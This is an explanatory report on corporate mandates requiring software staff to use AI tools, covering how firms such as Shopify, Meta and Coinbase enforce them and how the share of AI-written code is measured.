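# Corporate Mandates and Usage Metrics for AI Tools in Software Companies

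## How software is written and reviewed, and what an AI mandate is

An AI mandate is a commitment by a company's leaders that staff will use AI in their work. Many software companies have issued one since 2025. Some mandates are just a sentence in a memo, while others lead to the dismissal of employees who decline. Managers often attach numbers to them, such as a count of each employee's use of the tools or a target for the share of new code that AI writes. Over the same period, the tools became much better at programming, and people began to write and check less of the code themselves. It is unclear how much of this change is due to the mandates and how much to the better tools. Studying that question properly requires knowing what part people played in writing and checking code beforehand.

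### One change, from task to merge

A company keeps its code in repositories, shared stores that hold the current version of a product along with earlier ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that by 2026 had more than 1,000 repositories containing about 6.5 million lines of code.

Suppose an online shop's checkout page rejects some valid postcodes, and a developer has to fix it. She makes a working copy of the code, finds the faulty rule, rewrites a few lines and runs the tests. None of this affects customers yet. She then opens a pull request (PR), which is a proposal to add her change to the shared code. It shows the old and new lines side by side, under a title and a short explanation. Most PRs are small. At the company in the study by He and colleagues, the median PR changed 35 lines in early 2025, and an active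 developer opened about 21 a month. That monthly count is the developer's throughput, which executives like to set targets for.

Next a colleague reviews the PR. He reads the changed lines, perhaps asks why the rule treats Northern Ireland differently, and sends it back. She amends it and he looks again. This can take several rounds, and part of the time between the first saved edit and the end of the process is spent waiting for someone to be free. Reviewing is tiring, but it catches mistakes and spreads knowledge of the code, so that more than one person understands the checkout page when it next breaks.

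When the reviewer is satisfied, he approves the PR, and someone merges it, which makes it part of the product. If the fix breaks something else, a developer reverts it, usually by opening another PR that undoes the first. Companies and researchers often use the share of changes that are reverted as a sign of quality. This measure is very rough, because bad changes that go unnoticed aren't reverted, and code that works today can still be hard to maintain in two years.

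The word "reviewed" covers different events, and much of the later evidence depends on distinguishing them. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes at least one written comment. When a reviewer approves a change without commenting, the record doesn't show whether they read every line and found nothing to say or barely looked at it. In an automated review, an AI reviewer checks the PR instead of a person. Various software accounts produced about 38% of the review entries in the company's records and about half of the comments, so the researchers had to remove them before counting human activity. Even if a dashboard shows that every change was reviewed, a person may not have read every change.

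### Where a person can drop out

People talk loosely about AI "removing humans from the loop", which could mean any of four things in the postcode fix. The developer could describe the problem and have an AI system write the code. She and her colleague could both leave the new code unread. The company could let an AI reviewer or an automatic rule approve the change. Or the company could cut the developer's job or never hire her colleague.

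Writing code, reading it, approving it and staffing a team can each change without the others. A developer who has not typed a line of code in a month may still read everything the AI produces. A colleague may still approve PRs under their own name without reading them. A company can keep its whole staff after AI has taken over most of the writing, or shrink a team whose remaining members write by hand.

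Tool logs and labels on pull requests give a fair idea of who or what wrote the code. An approval has a name and a time on it, and payroll records show who is employed. Reading is arguably the part that matters most for whether anyone understands the product, but it leaves almost no trace unless the reader comments, so claims about it have to rest on indirect signs.

### Autocompletion, coding agents and tool logs

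The older kind of AI coding tool, autocompletion, suggests the next few lines as a developer types. She sees each suggestion before accepting or ignoring it, and she decides at every step what the code will do. A coding agent is given a whole task instead. It can search the repository, edit files, run the tests, and try again when they fail. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives the description of a problem, writes the change, and opens a PR with its own explanation. A human reviewer then comments, and the agent revises the code and replies, though some agents could not yet answer review comments. A person still reviews the code in this example, but an AI reviewer can do that too. The paper's dataset holds 932,791 PRs that five such agents had written by August 2025, in 116,211 repositories on GitHub, the main site where developers share code.

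Both kinds of tool run on language models, which read and write text in tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and vendors bill by the token. An agent uses tokens on everything it reads, including files it never changes and the output of failed tests. Its token count therefore measures how much text the model has processed, and two developers can use very different numbers of tokens to reach the same 35-line fix.

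The tools log this for each user. The logs that He and colleagues studied came from Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They gave monthly figures for each developer on the lines AI suggested, the lines it wrote, the rate at which the developer accepted suggestions, and the spending on tokens. Such logs are tempting for employers to use because they already exist, are linked to named developers, and look like a measure of effort.

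Usage logs measure only use, and even that depends on the threshold chosen. The study counted a developer as an AI user in any month with at least one accepted line in Cursor, or with any lines or spending in Claude Code. That rule is sensible for dating when someone started using AI, but it groups a person who accepted a single line with a person who runs agents all day. The logs also did not show which AI model a developer was using, and Cursor's did not express spending in dollars. The company separately labeled whether AI had written each PR, using a process that the researchers could not observe.

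Acceptance rates offer some evidence that a tool is helping. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which the acceptance rate predicted developers' perceived productivity better than crude counts of output did. But perceived productivity can differ from actual productivity, and the measure suits autocompletion better than agents, where a developer may accept or reject a whole day's work at once.

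### What counts as a mandate

He and colleagues use "mandate" for a range of top-down commitments, from stated expectations to enforced adoption. The e-commerce company Shopify, for example, told employees that using AI well was part of everyone's job, while the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who would not adopt the tools. The term does not imply that a company enforced adoption.

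The broad definition is useful because companies move between weaker and stronger mandates, and a mild expectation can become part of a performance review without a new announcement. But it also means that saying a mandate made developers use AI tells us very little unless we know what kind of mandate it was. A developer who ignores a memo that carries no penalty loses nothing, so if her colleagues all use AI after the same memo, it is hard to say that they were forced.

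Mandates also differ in what they require. A company may require engineers to use AI tools, which it can check directly in logs. The company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output instead. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their productivity within twelve months with the help of AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. An engineer could in principle have met this target without using AI, which would be impossible under a usage target. The company also paid for the tools without capping tokens, so engineers did not have to choose between following the mandate and staying within a budget.

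### How common AI use is in 2026

By 2026 most developers use AI, whether or not their employer requires it. The broadest recent source is the yearly survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, though fewer than half of the respondents answered the main questions about attitudes to AI. *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), a summary by the software training firm Ardan Labs, reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work.

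People misquote the survey on daily use. For example, He and colleagues cite it for the claim that over 70% of developers use AI daily. The 73% figure in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) is a share of only those who already use coding assistants or agents. Even if all of the 83% used such a tool, daily users would make up about 61% of respondents. That fits with a smaller poll from early in the year, Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), in which 58% used AI at work every day, up from 47% in the 2025 survey. Roughly three in five is therefore a safer figure than seven in ten. The survey's overview page also gives 80% as the share of respondents who use AI for at least an hour a day. This figure appears to have the same problem, because the matching chart of hours covers only daily users.

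Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The 2026 figure of 83% isn't directly comparable, so it doesn't show that growth has nearly stopped. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), the survey used to ask about AI in the respondent's development process, but in 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in the respondent's role at work and gave a list of tools to tick. It also stopped asking whether respondents were developers by profession. The sample was never random, because Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and mailing list. People who now take all their questions to an AI chatbot have less reason to visit the site and see the invitation.

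The biggest change has been in the kind of tool people use. AI agents can take over the writing of code altogether, and in an April 2026 poll, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used them at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. Many companies issued their AI mandates over roughly the same period.

The other commonly cited survey comes from DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, including developers and product managers, used AI in their work, for a median of two hours a day. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) relays DORA's announcement that it would not run a survey in 2026, so these figures from September 2025 will remain its latest for some time.

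Developers who use AI don't necessarily hand their work over to it. The main uses in the Stack Overflow results are generating code in areas the developer already knows (67%) and debugging (61%), while only 20% use AI to deploy software or to run and repair live systems. Answers about trust in the 2026 survey suggest that most developers think a person should still read what AI produces. The largest group, 48%, trust AI output when they can easily verify it, and under 7% trust it for many tasks including important decisions.

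### Told to, or persuaded

There are two explanations for why people are doing less software work themselves. One is that their companies require it. Executives set targets, managers watch the logs, and developers give AI work they would otherwise have done themselves, whether or not the result is better. The other is that the tools have become good enough that developers would delegate the same work without being told to. On this view, the mandate mostly sets a date for a change that was already happening.

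Survey numbers alone are not enough to tell whether developers use AI tools because of pressure from employers or because the tools are useful. In the April poll, 40% of developers used agents daily, as did 50% of senior executives, who tend to issue the mandates. The figure was 28% for academic researchers and 38% for students. Stack Overflow suggests that researchers and students lag partly because they lack the productivity goals of a workplace, which would support the pressure explanation. That may be right about researchers, but students, who have no employer pushing them, are only two points behind developers. If anything, this suggests that people use the tools because they are useful.

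A mandate within a single company reaches everyone on the same day, so its effects are hard to separate from those of anything else that changed across the company around then, such as a new AI model. He and colleagues therefore chose not to estimate a separate direct effect of the mandate. They treat it as the catalyst for adoption and measure what happened when each developer began to use AI, compared with colleagues under the same mandate whose use had not changed. This does much to isolate the effect of using the tools, but it doesn't show how many of those developers would have started without the mandate.

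If developers use AI tools mainly because of pressure from their employers, use should jump when a company mandates it, be highest where managers measure it, and fall when they stop measuring it. If developers use the tools mainly because they are useful, they should adopt them before anyone asks, self-employed developers should use them about as much as employees do, and use should be concentrated on tasks where the tools perform well.

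Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, a reviewer might approve forty PRs in an afternoon without reading them because he has run out of time. Nobody told him to stop reading, and he may not think the AI's code is good enough to go unread. Whether that counts as pressure depends on why there were so many PRs. An executive may have set a target for merged PRs, or agents may have made them very easy to write.

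## What the directives demand and how they are enforced

The pressure an AI mandate puts on developers depends on what it requires and what happens to people who ignore it. The best-known mandate, at Shopify, sets no quota and names no penalty. Other companies have made AI use a criterion in performance reviews, required a minimum level of use, or fired engineers who refused to start using it. Some executives published their mandates or described them in interviews. Others wrote to staff privately, and outsiders know the wording only through journalists who saw a leaked memo.

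### Shopify's six points

Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, wrote his memo on 20 March 2025 and posted the full text on X on 7 April, explaining that someone was already leaking it and would presumably present it in bad faith. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, called it a "self-leaked memo". Lütke had encouraged staff to experiment with AI the summer before, but he now thought this had been "too much of a suggestion". The memo replaces that suggestion with six points.

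The first is that using AI effectively is a fundamental expectation of everyone at the company. Lütke tells employees they are welcome to try opting out, but he can't see it working. He doesn't say what would happen to those who opt out. He comes closest to a threat when he remarks that, in a company growing by 20 to 40% a year, people have to improve at least that fast "just to re-qualify".

Lütke's second point is that AI exploration should dominate the prototype phase of a project, when a team builds rough early versions to find out whether an idea works. His reason is that AI takes a fraction of the time to produce something colleagues can look at and use. This is the only stage of work at which he specifies that staff must use AI, and it is the stage where bad code does the least harm.

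Third, Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer review questionnaires, so both colleagues and managers would assess it. Lütke presents this mainly as a way to help employees. He suspects that many people write one prompt, get a disappointing answer and give up, and he thinks feedback from peers would keep them going. The memo doesn't include the questions or details of how much the answers count.

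The fourth point is that employees direct their own learning but share what they find. Developers get Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code already set up, staff use Slack channels to share prompts that worked, and teams set aside time for AI in monthly business reviews.

The fifth rule, on headcount, requires a team to show why it can't get the work done using AI before it asks for more people or resources. Lütke suggests that teams imagine their area with autonomous AI agents already on the team. This is the strictest rule in the memo, since a team that can't show this doesn't get the new hire. It is also the only one about staffing, and a team could comply with it while using very little AI day to day. Finally, Lütke writes that all of this applies to him and the executive team too.

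An individual employee who ignored the memo therefore risked a worse review and the displeasure of a chief executive who was very enthusiastic about AI, though how much AI use counted in reviews was unknown. Lütke wrote that he had seen colleagues use AI to get a hundred times the work done, but he gave no example. BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can’t do the job*, one of the first news reports, contrasted such claims with a 2023 study that found AI tools raised customer support agents' productivity by 14% on average.

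Many Shopify developers were using AI long before the memo. Farhan Thawar, the company's head of engineering, brought in GitHub Copilot, then an autocompletion tool, a year before the release of ChatGPT. He told the venture capital firm First Round that adoption "pretty quickly" reached 80%. The memo didn't cause that adoption, but an executive had introduced the tool, and it was not yet an agent. First Round thinks the memo accelerated something already under way. The software company Box, the freelance marketplace Fiverr and even the prime minister of Canada soon published their own versions of the memo.

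### AI use as a review criterion

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers about assessing their staff. Only Business Insider's reporters are known to have seen the email, so every account of it derives from theirs. *'No Longer Optional'* (Davis, 2025) reports that Liuson told managers to consider the use of internal AI tools in performance reviews, and wrote that using AI was "core to every role and every level". *Microsoft Reportedly Moves to Link Employee Reviews With AI Usage* (Carey, 2025) quotes another line, in which she asks managers to make AI part of their "holistic reflections" on a person's performance.

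That wording leaves nearly everything to the manager's judgment. It sets no minimum amount of use and no fixed penalty for falling short, so two managers could reasonably apply it in opposite ways. It also applies less widely than the phrase about every role suggests, because Liuson was writing to only some of Microsoft's managers. Davis adds that Microsoft was considering a formal metric, which would have made the criterion easier to predict and probably easier to game.

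Meta applied the idea to its whole staff. In November 2025 Janelle Gale, its head of people, announced in an internal memo that "AI-driven impact" would become a core expectation in reviews from 2026. This memo also became public through Business Insider. According to The Daily Star's *Meta to measure employee performance by 'AI impact'* (2025), the criterion would not affect reviews for 2025, but Meta encouraged employees to record their achievements with AI in their self-assessments. Employees would thus supply much of the evidence that managers would judge. *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in February that the policy was in force.

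Accounts of the memo differ on what Meta would reward. HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025) reports that employees will gain if they score highly on AI usage. The Daily Star describes rewards for using AI to deliver results and build productive tools. People Matters' *Meta warns employees* gives Gale's phrase as "technology-driven impact" and reports that staff must show how AI improves or speeds up their work. An engineer who runs agents all day but ships nothing useful could be rewarded under the first account but not under the other two. All three quote the word "impact", which suggests that Gale meant results, but an engineer unsure what a manager will notice might well use more AI to be safe.

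People Matters reports that Meta's AI-use criterion would influence promotions and pay. In January 2026 Meta was also introducing a review system called Checkpoint, which sorts employees into four groups and applies a different multiplier to each group's base bonus, according to internal documents described in Fortune's *Meta is changing its performance review to reward output over effort* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the review programme was changing. AI use is only one factor in a rating, and nobody outside Meta can work out how much of a bonus depends on it.

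By early 2026 several of the largest technology companies were doing something similar. Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found companies of all sizes tracking AI use, from 300-person startups to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Google was including AI use in some software engineers' reviews for the first time. Managers at Amazon Web Services had dashboards showing how much each engineer used the tools, and considered adoption when deciding on promotions. For some jobs, employers won't consider candidates who can't demonstrate fluency with AI, according to OODA Loop's *Tech Firms Aren’t Just Encouraging Their Workers to Use AI*. These examples come from prominent companies, not a representative sample, so they don't show what share of developers work under such rules. They also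 mix tracking with enforcement, and many more companies may look at usage figures than act on them.

Chinese companies have also put AI into appraisals. Huxiu's *多少大厂牛马正在被强迫使用AI？* (2026), a magazine article about compulsory AI use at Chinese technology companies, cites a report that staff in Alibaba's e-commerce business have several AI measures among their formal objectives, including the penetration rate of AI tools and the rate at which problem orders are resolved. The delivery company Meituan counts growth from AI as a key half-yearly figure and includes it in appraisals. An employee can raise a penetration rate just by opening the tool more often, but resolving more problem orders requires the tool or the employee to do something for a customer.

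A more recent mandate, at the HR and payroll company Remote, has an unusually clear test. Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course*, reported in November that anyone who didn't take the course would miss expectations in their performance review. The chief executive, Job van der Voort, told Fortune that this was about "getting with the times". An employee can finish the course and then work just as before, so the mandate pushes employees to learn about AI more than to hand work to it.

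### Minimum quotas

A quota removes the manager's discretion. Huxiu describes one at an internet company in Shenzhen, through a young developer given the pseudonym Liu Ming. In early 2026 the company had every programmer install a system that estimates how much of their code AI wrote. When a programmer uploads finished code to the repository, the system labels each part as AI-written or handwritten and returns the percentage written by AI. Liu's department requires each programmer to score above 80% and checks every quarter. A lower score can reduce that quarter's performance rating.

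Liu, a recent graduate, scored about 92% without difficulty, but some of his colleagues had more trouble. The system can tell AI code from handwritten code only if programmers follow a set procedure, which some with their own habits resent. It also has bugs. Every day, Liu saw programmers post screenshots in the system's discussion group, demanding to know why it had counted their AI code as handwritten. Under this rule, a developer who fixes a fault by hand in two minutes lowers their score, even if explaining the fault to an agent would take ten.

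Luo Fuli, who leads work on large AI models at the electronics company Xiaomi, said publicly that team members who had fewer than 100 conversations with AI a day could resign. Huxiu reports the statement and the controversy that followed, but no resignations. In an eight-hour day, 100 conversations is about one every five minutes. The statement may have been more a boast about the team's culture than a rule that anyone tracked. The team also builds AI models for a living, so its members are not typical developers.

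Managers can in effect set a minimum for AI use without announcing one. A contract worker whom the games company NetEase laid off in April 2026 told the magazine that staff used AI through a platform that deducted credits from their accounts. At first he worried about using up his credits too fast, but he later learned that the company wanted people to use more. NetEase hadn't set a public threshold, he said, but superiors called in employees with especially low totals to ask about their AI use.

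The most extreme rule in the article comes from Chen Hang, the founder of the workplace app DingTalk, who said in a public talk in April 2026 that staff may not write documents or take meeting notes themselves, because AI does both. He promised to criticize anyone whose document he found to be human-written. The rule covers documents rather than code, and the only penalty is criticism, but it goes well beyond anything in Lütke's memo in removing people from a task.

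American employers have also set minimums. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report from November that some workplaces require employees to use a specific number of tokens or log a certain amount of time on AI platforms. These requirements are even less directly tied to the work than the Shenzhen rule, which at least requires the AI to produce some code.

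### Dismissal at Coinbase and IgniteTech

Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the company's mandate on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. Coinbase had bought enterprise licences for Copilot and Cursor, and Armstrong wanted every engineer to use them. *Coinbase’s CEO Fired Software Engineers Who Didn’t Adopt AI Tools* (Shibu, 2025) reports that colleagues told him it could take up to six months to get half the engineers using the tools. He found this far too slow. He said he "went rogue" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI*) and posted an order in Slack that every engineer must get set up with the tools by the end of the week. He would meet anyone who hadn't on Saturday to find out why.

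Armstrong said a couple of people on the Saturday call had not done it. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and the others "got fired". He acknowledged that some employees disliked the heavy-handed approach but thought it had made the company's priorities clear.

Coinbase dismissed engineers for failing to meet a small demand. Armstrong told engineers that they did not have to use the tools every day until they had received some training. Even an engineer who doubted the tools could have kept their job by installing Cursor on Friday afternoon. Few engineers seem to have been dismissed, though Armstrong didn't give a number and Coinbase did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment. None of these reports includes a dismissed engineer's account.

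He also didn't say when this happened, as HCAMag's *Why Coinbase's CEO fired engineers who didn't adopt AI* points out. Some coverage places it in August 2025, apparently confusing the date of the order with that of the podcast. In *Tools for Developer Productivity at Coinbase*, Coinbase employees Cesmat and Venkatramani write that the company began working with Cursor in the summer of 2024 and that every engineer had used it by February 2025. If that is right, the order probably came no later than February, before Shopify's memo.

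The threat of dismissal may explain why the last few engineers opened Cursor, but it explains less well how engineers used it afterwards. Cesmat and Venkatramani found that adoption rose fastest among teams building user interfaces, working with less sensitive data or writing tests, while teams working on low-level systems, cloud infrastructure and the core of the exchange saw no comparable gain in productivity. They write that Coinbase shouldn't expect all teams to adopt AI for coding. Armstrong's order applied to all engineers, so if they were using AI out of fear, use should have been more even. But company rules also contributed to the difference. Coinbase's "repository sensitivity matrix" sets conditions that a repository's owners must meet before anyone may use AI tools on its code.

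Coinbase kept tracking AI use after the deadline. Engineering leaders receive monthly figures on it, alongside figures on bugs, incidents and release speed. Even so, the head of the team that helps engineers use AI told the podcast Syntax, in *Is Coinbase Really Writing Half Their Code With AI?* (2025), that he wouldn't call the tools strictly mandatory and that he thought everyone wanted to use them. Perhaps everyone did by October 2025, but one would also expect to hear such a claim at a company where everybody knows about the Saturday meeting.

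On 3 September 2025, Armstrong posted on X that AI was writing about 40% of Coinbase's daily code and that he wanted a higher share. In the same post, he wrote that this code "needs to be reviewed and understood" and that some areas of the business could not use it (The Block, *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase’s daily code is AI-generated*, 2025). His colleague on Syntax was stricter, saying that AI should never make the final decision, that developers remain responsible for what it writes on their behalf, and that all of it goes through the usual review. A practical reason for review, according to Cesmat and Venkatramani, is that bugs at Coinbase have increased as AI use has grown.

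None of these accounts describes how Coinbase would check that code is "understood", which is a demanding standard. In a customer story published by Cursor, which has an interest in the matter, Coinbase engineering director Turakhia predicts that line-by-line human review will fall toward zero as agents take over. There is no record of Armstrong ordering engineers to stop reviewing code. Fortune (2026) reported that he later cited AI's effect on the company's work as an influence on layoffs in May 2026.

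Dismissals went much further at the software company IgniteTech. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, replaced 80% of the staff after workers refused to embrace AI, and says he would do it again, according to Puri (2026), in *Tech CEO Replaced 80% of Staff After Workers Refused to Embrace AI*. "Refused" is the employer's account. If Vaughan filled the jobs with people who liked AI better, as "replaced" implies, the mandate changed who did the work but did not necessarily reduce the number of people doing it.

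### Should employers compel AI use?

Critics of these directives make two complaints, one of which is about judgment. The research firm Forrester liked parts of Lütke's memo, such as the emphasis on sharing what works, but its *What You Can Learn From Shopify’s CEO’s Memo On Workforce AI* advises companies to be "judicious, not reflexive" about AI, which means considering whether it suits a task before using it. Huxiu reports a complaint from an Alibaba employee whose department required AI-generated analysis reports. The same prompt and data gave a different analysis every time, and the only way to deal with an error was to run the whole thing again. The employee said they could have done the job three times over in Excel. This is a single anonymous post, but it describes the kind of waste that Forrester's advice would prevent.

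The other complaint is that workers would adopt good tools without being ordered to. Dash (2025), in *AI first is the new return to office*, asks whether anyone's boss ever had to send a memo demanding that they use a smartphone, or made Slack part of a performance review. He remembers offices adopting spreadsheets, email and the web without such pressure. On this view, a mandate is evidence that the tools aren't useful enough. Engineers also shouldn't need much persuading to use tools that save as much time as some executives claim. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, made Cursor or Copilot compulsory for its engineers in 2025 and said that the tools had cut experiments from three or four days to one hour.

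GitHub, the coding platform owned by Microsoft, expected every employee to use AI tools such as Copilot, whatever their role. Thomas Dohmke, then its chief executive, argued that employers require tools all the time. Storyboard18's *GitHub makes AI usage mandatory for all employees, says CEO Thomas Dohmke* quotes him on the podcast Decoder comparing this with the rule that everybody at GitHub uses GitHub, and saying he would never let anyone opt out of that rule.

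He is right that Dash's history is selective. Developers usually can't refuse to use their company's repository or task tracker. But those systems are shared, and one person who doesn't use them makes everyone else's work harder. A developer who writes a good fix by hand and opens an ordinary pull request doesn't cause colleagues that trouble. GitHub also sells Copilot, so its chief executive had reasons most employers don't have for wanting staff to use it.

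Lütke has a better reply, which explains why people might not adopt a tool that would help them. He argues that people learn to use AI well only "by using it a lot", and that their first results are often poor. Someone who judges the tool by its first answer will therefore drop it too early. People could see the value of spreadsheets and smartphones sooner. If he is right, a company can have reason to mandate a useful tool, and a memo does not prove that the tools are bad or that developers would never have adopted them.

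The argument supports training, time to practise and perhaps an order to try the tools, which is roughly what Armstrong's one-week deadline required. It doesn't justify the firings and does little to justify quotas. Dohmke himself didn't want managers to count lines of AI-written code, which he said would be "easily gamified", according to Telecomlive's *GitHub ex-CEO Thomas Dohmke*. He thought they should consider whether a person is willing to learn. A developer who has worked with agents every day for a year and still writes a third of her code by hand has shown that willingness, and has presumably learned where the agents fail, but she would miss the target every quarter in Liu Ming's department.

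## Measuring the share of code written by AI

Liu Ming's department wants more than 80% of its code to come from AI, and Coinbase's chief executive put his own company at about 40% in September 2025. Any such figure is a fraction:

AI share of code = A / (A + H)

Here A is the amount of new code that a company attributes to AI, and H is all the other new code it counts. People usually treat H as human-written code, although it can include code that nobody typed. To get a percentage, a company has to decide what unit to use, when to count, how much AI help makes code count as AI code, and what belongs in H. These choices can more than double the result, and most companies that publish a percentage don't explain them.

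### Units, timing and "assisted" code

The share of code written by AI can be measured in characters, lines or pull requests (PRs). Counting characters suits autocompletion, because a developer often types half a line and lets the tool finish it, and a line count would have to credit the whole line to one or the other. Lines make more sense for agents, which write whole files, but a long file of routine test data then counts for more than a short, difficult fix. PRs are the coarsest unit. If each PR is only labeled as AI or not, one in which an agent corrected a single line counts as much as one that an agent wrote entirely.

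The measured share depends on when a company counts, because developers don't keep all the AI-generated code they accept. If a developer accepts a 40-line function, runs it, and deletes most of it, a count at acceptance includes all 40 lines as AI-written, while a count at the merge includes only the few that remain. Accepted code is easier to count because the editor can log it immediately. To count the code that remains, a company has to track where each line came from until the merge.

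Companies also differ on whether to count only code that AI wrote or also code it "assisted" with. Assistance can mean drafting a whole feature or, arguably, suggesting a better name for a variable. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Its 1,149 respondents, who write code or manage developers, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. They had to decide for themselves what counted as significant assistance. EconoTimes points out that the share for the software industry as a whole remains unmeasured.

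### Google's formula and pasted code

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) defines the share of code written with AI as the number of characters developers accept from AI suggestions, divided by the sum of those characters and the ones developers type. Google's share was 50% in June 2024. The figure covers only the company's internal code autocompletion and excludes text that developers copy and paste.

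Leaving pasted text out of the denominator greatly raises the measured share of code written by AI. *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features* (Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports the share both ways for the same four weeks of March 2025. It was 70.6% without pasted text and 28.7% with it, even though the lower figure still excluded whole-file pastes and any paste of 1,000 characters or more.

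The two percentages together imply that, out of every 100 characters, AI completion supplied about 29, and developers typed about 12 and pasted about 59. Both figures are accurate, but the higher one is better for estimating how much typing the tool replaces, and the lower one for estimating how much of the new text came straight from the tool. The lower figure counts all pasted text as non-AI, so a developer who pastes in a function written by a chatbot lowers the AI share.

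Pasted text may also explain a discrepancy in Google's public figures. *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the AI share of new code at just over a quarter in October 2024, four months after the 50% figure. AI use at Google is very unlikely to have halved in that time. Pichai didn't specify a formula, but he probably used one with pasted text in the denominator.

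The formula also suits code completion much better than agents. An agent can edit a dozen files without a developer accepting any characters in an editor, so a company has to count its work another way. When Pichai announced a share of 75% in April 2026, Google was moving to what he called "agentic workflows", according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. If Google changed its formula to include agents, part of the rise since 2024 comes from counting more kinds of AI code.

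### How tools attribute code to AI

Google could count accepted characters because it logs what its engineers do in its own editor. Other companies can start from the logs of Cursor or Claude Code. But these logs are made as the code is written, so a company can't tell from them alone which lines reached the product, or whether a developer rewrote them first.

The system at Liu Ming's company works later, when a programmer uploads finished code. The errors that Huxiu describes understate AI's share, because AI code written outside the set procedure is counted as handwritten.

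Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic counts lines merged to production, the code that runs its products and systems. According to a footnote, the attribution process misses some of Claude's lines. The share not attributed to Claude therefore overstates how much people wrote by hand, especially since it also includes code that other programs generated automatically.

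According to the same footnote, Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher figure, 90% or more, because they were also counting scripts and experimental code. Much of that code presumably never becomes part of a product. A company could therefore quote the higher figure to impress people or the lower one to be careful, even though both describe the same engineers.

Other companies label whole pull requests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an AI label rose to about 90%.

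### One team's work counted three ways

Suppose a team merges ten PRs in a week. Its developers accept 700 lines from an AI tool, then delete or replace 300 of them, so 400 survive. They also type 600 lines, including the replacements, all of which survive. Nine of the PRs have an AI label.

| What the company counts | Calculation | AI share of code |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with an AI label | 9 / 10 | 90% |
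| Accepted lines | 700 / (700 + 600) | 54% |
| Surviving lines | 400 / (400 + 600) | 40% |

With a target of 50%, this team would pass easily if measured by PRs, pass narrowly if measured by accepted lines, and fail if measured by surviving lines. Its manager could truthfully report that AI was involved in 90% of changes, even though most of the code the team merged is handwritten.

The gap can be much wider than this. Nine labeled PRs could contain as few as nine lines of AI code in total, under 1% of the 1,000 lines merged, or AI could have written every line in them. Readers can therefore infer very little about the percentage of lines written by AI from the percentage of PRs labeled, unless the company also reports how much AI code a typical labeled PR contains.

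### More AI code or less human code

Even a carefully defined share can rise for different reasons. According to Shibu, for example, AI wrote 33% of Coinbase's code in August 2025, and Armstrong wanted 50% by the end of September.

If a company produces 300 lines of code a day, 100 from AI and 200 from people, the AI share is one third. The share rises to one half if AI output doubles to 200 lines and developers still write 200, which brings the total to 400. It also reaches one half if the total stays at 300 and AI and people write 150 lines each, so developers write a quarter less than before. The share would also be one half if AI output stayed at 100 lines and human output fell by half, perhaps because the company had laid off half its developers.

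The share depends only on the ratio of A to H, so it can't distinguish between these cases. Google's rise from 25% to 75% could mean that AI code grew ninefold, human code stayed the same and the total tripled. It could equally mean that the total stayed the same and human code fell by two thirds. Without the totals, people who cite the rising percentage as proof that AI is replacing programmers are assuming something close to the second case, and people who cite it as proof of higher productivity are assuming something close to the first.

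Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which allows a rough estimate of how much code Claude didn't write. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, of which Claude wrote 3, and 800 lines a day in 2026. The lines not written by Claude would have risen from 97 to 160 a day if Claude wrote 80% of the 2026 code, but fallen by about a sixth, to 80, if it wrote 90%.

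Anthropic's published figures don't show whether its engineers write less code by hand than they used to. They probably do, because attribution has gaps and some of the code not attributed to Claude is automatically generated. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months. But nearly all of the change in the AI share came from growth in Claude's output, and Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

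Tabachnyk and colleagues at Google call the AI share a "proxy" for productivity. They measured output separately, testing how another AI feature, Transform Code, affected the number of changes that developers submitted. Transform Code edits selected code according to a short written instruction. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in output among about 36,000 developers who began using the feature during 2024 with the change over the same period among 18,000 who had not done so by December.

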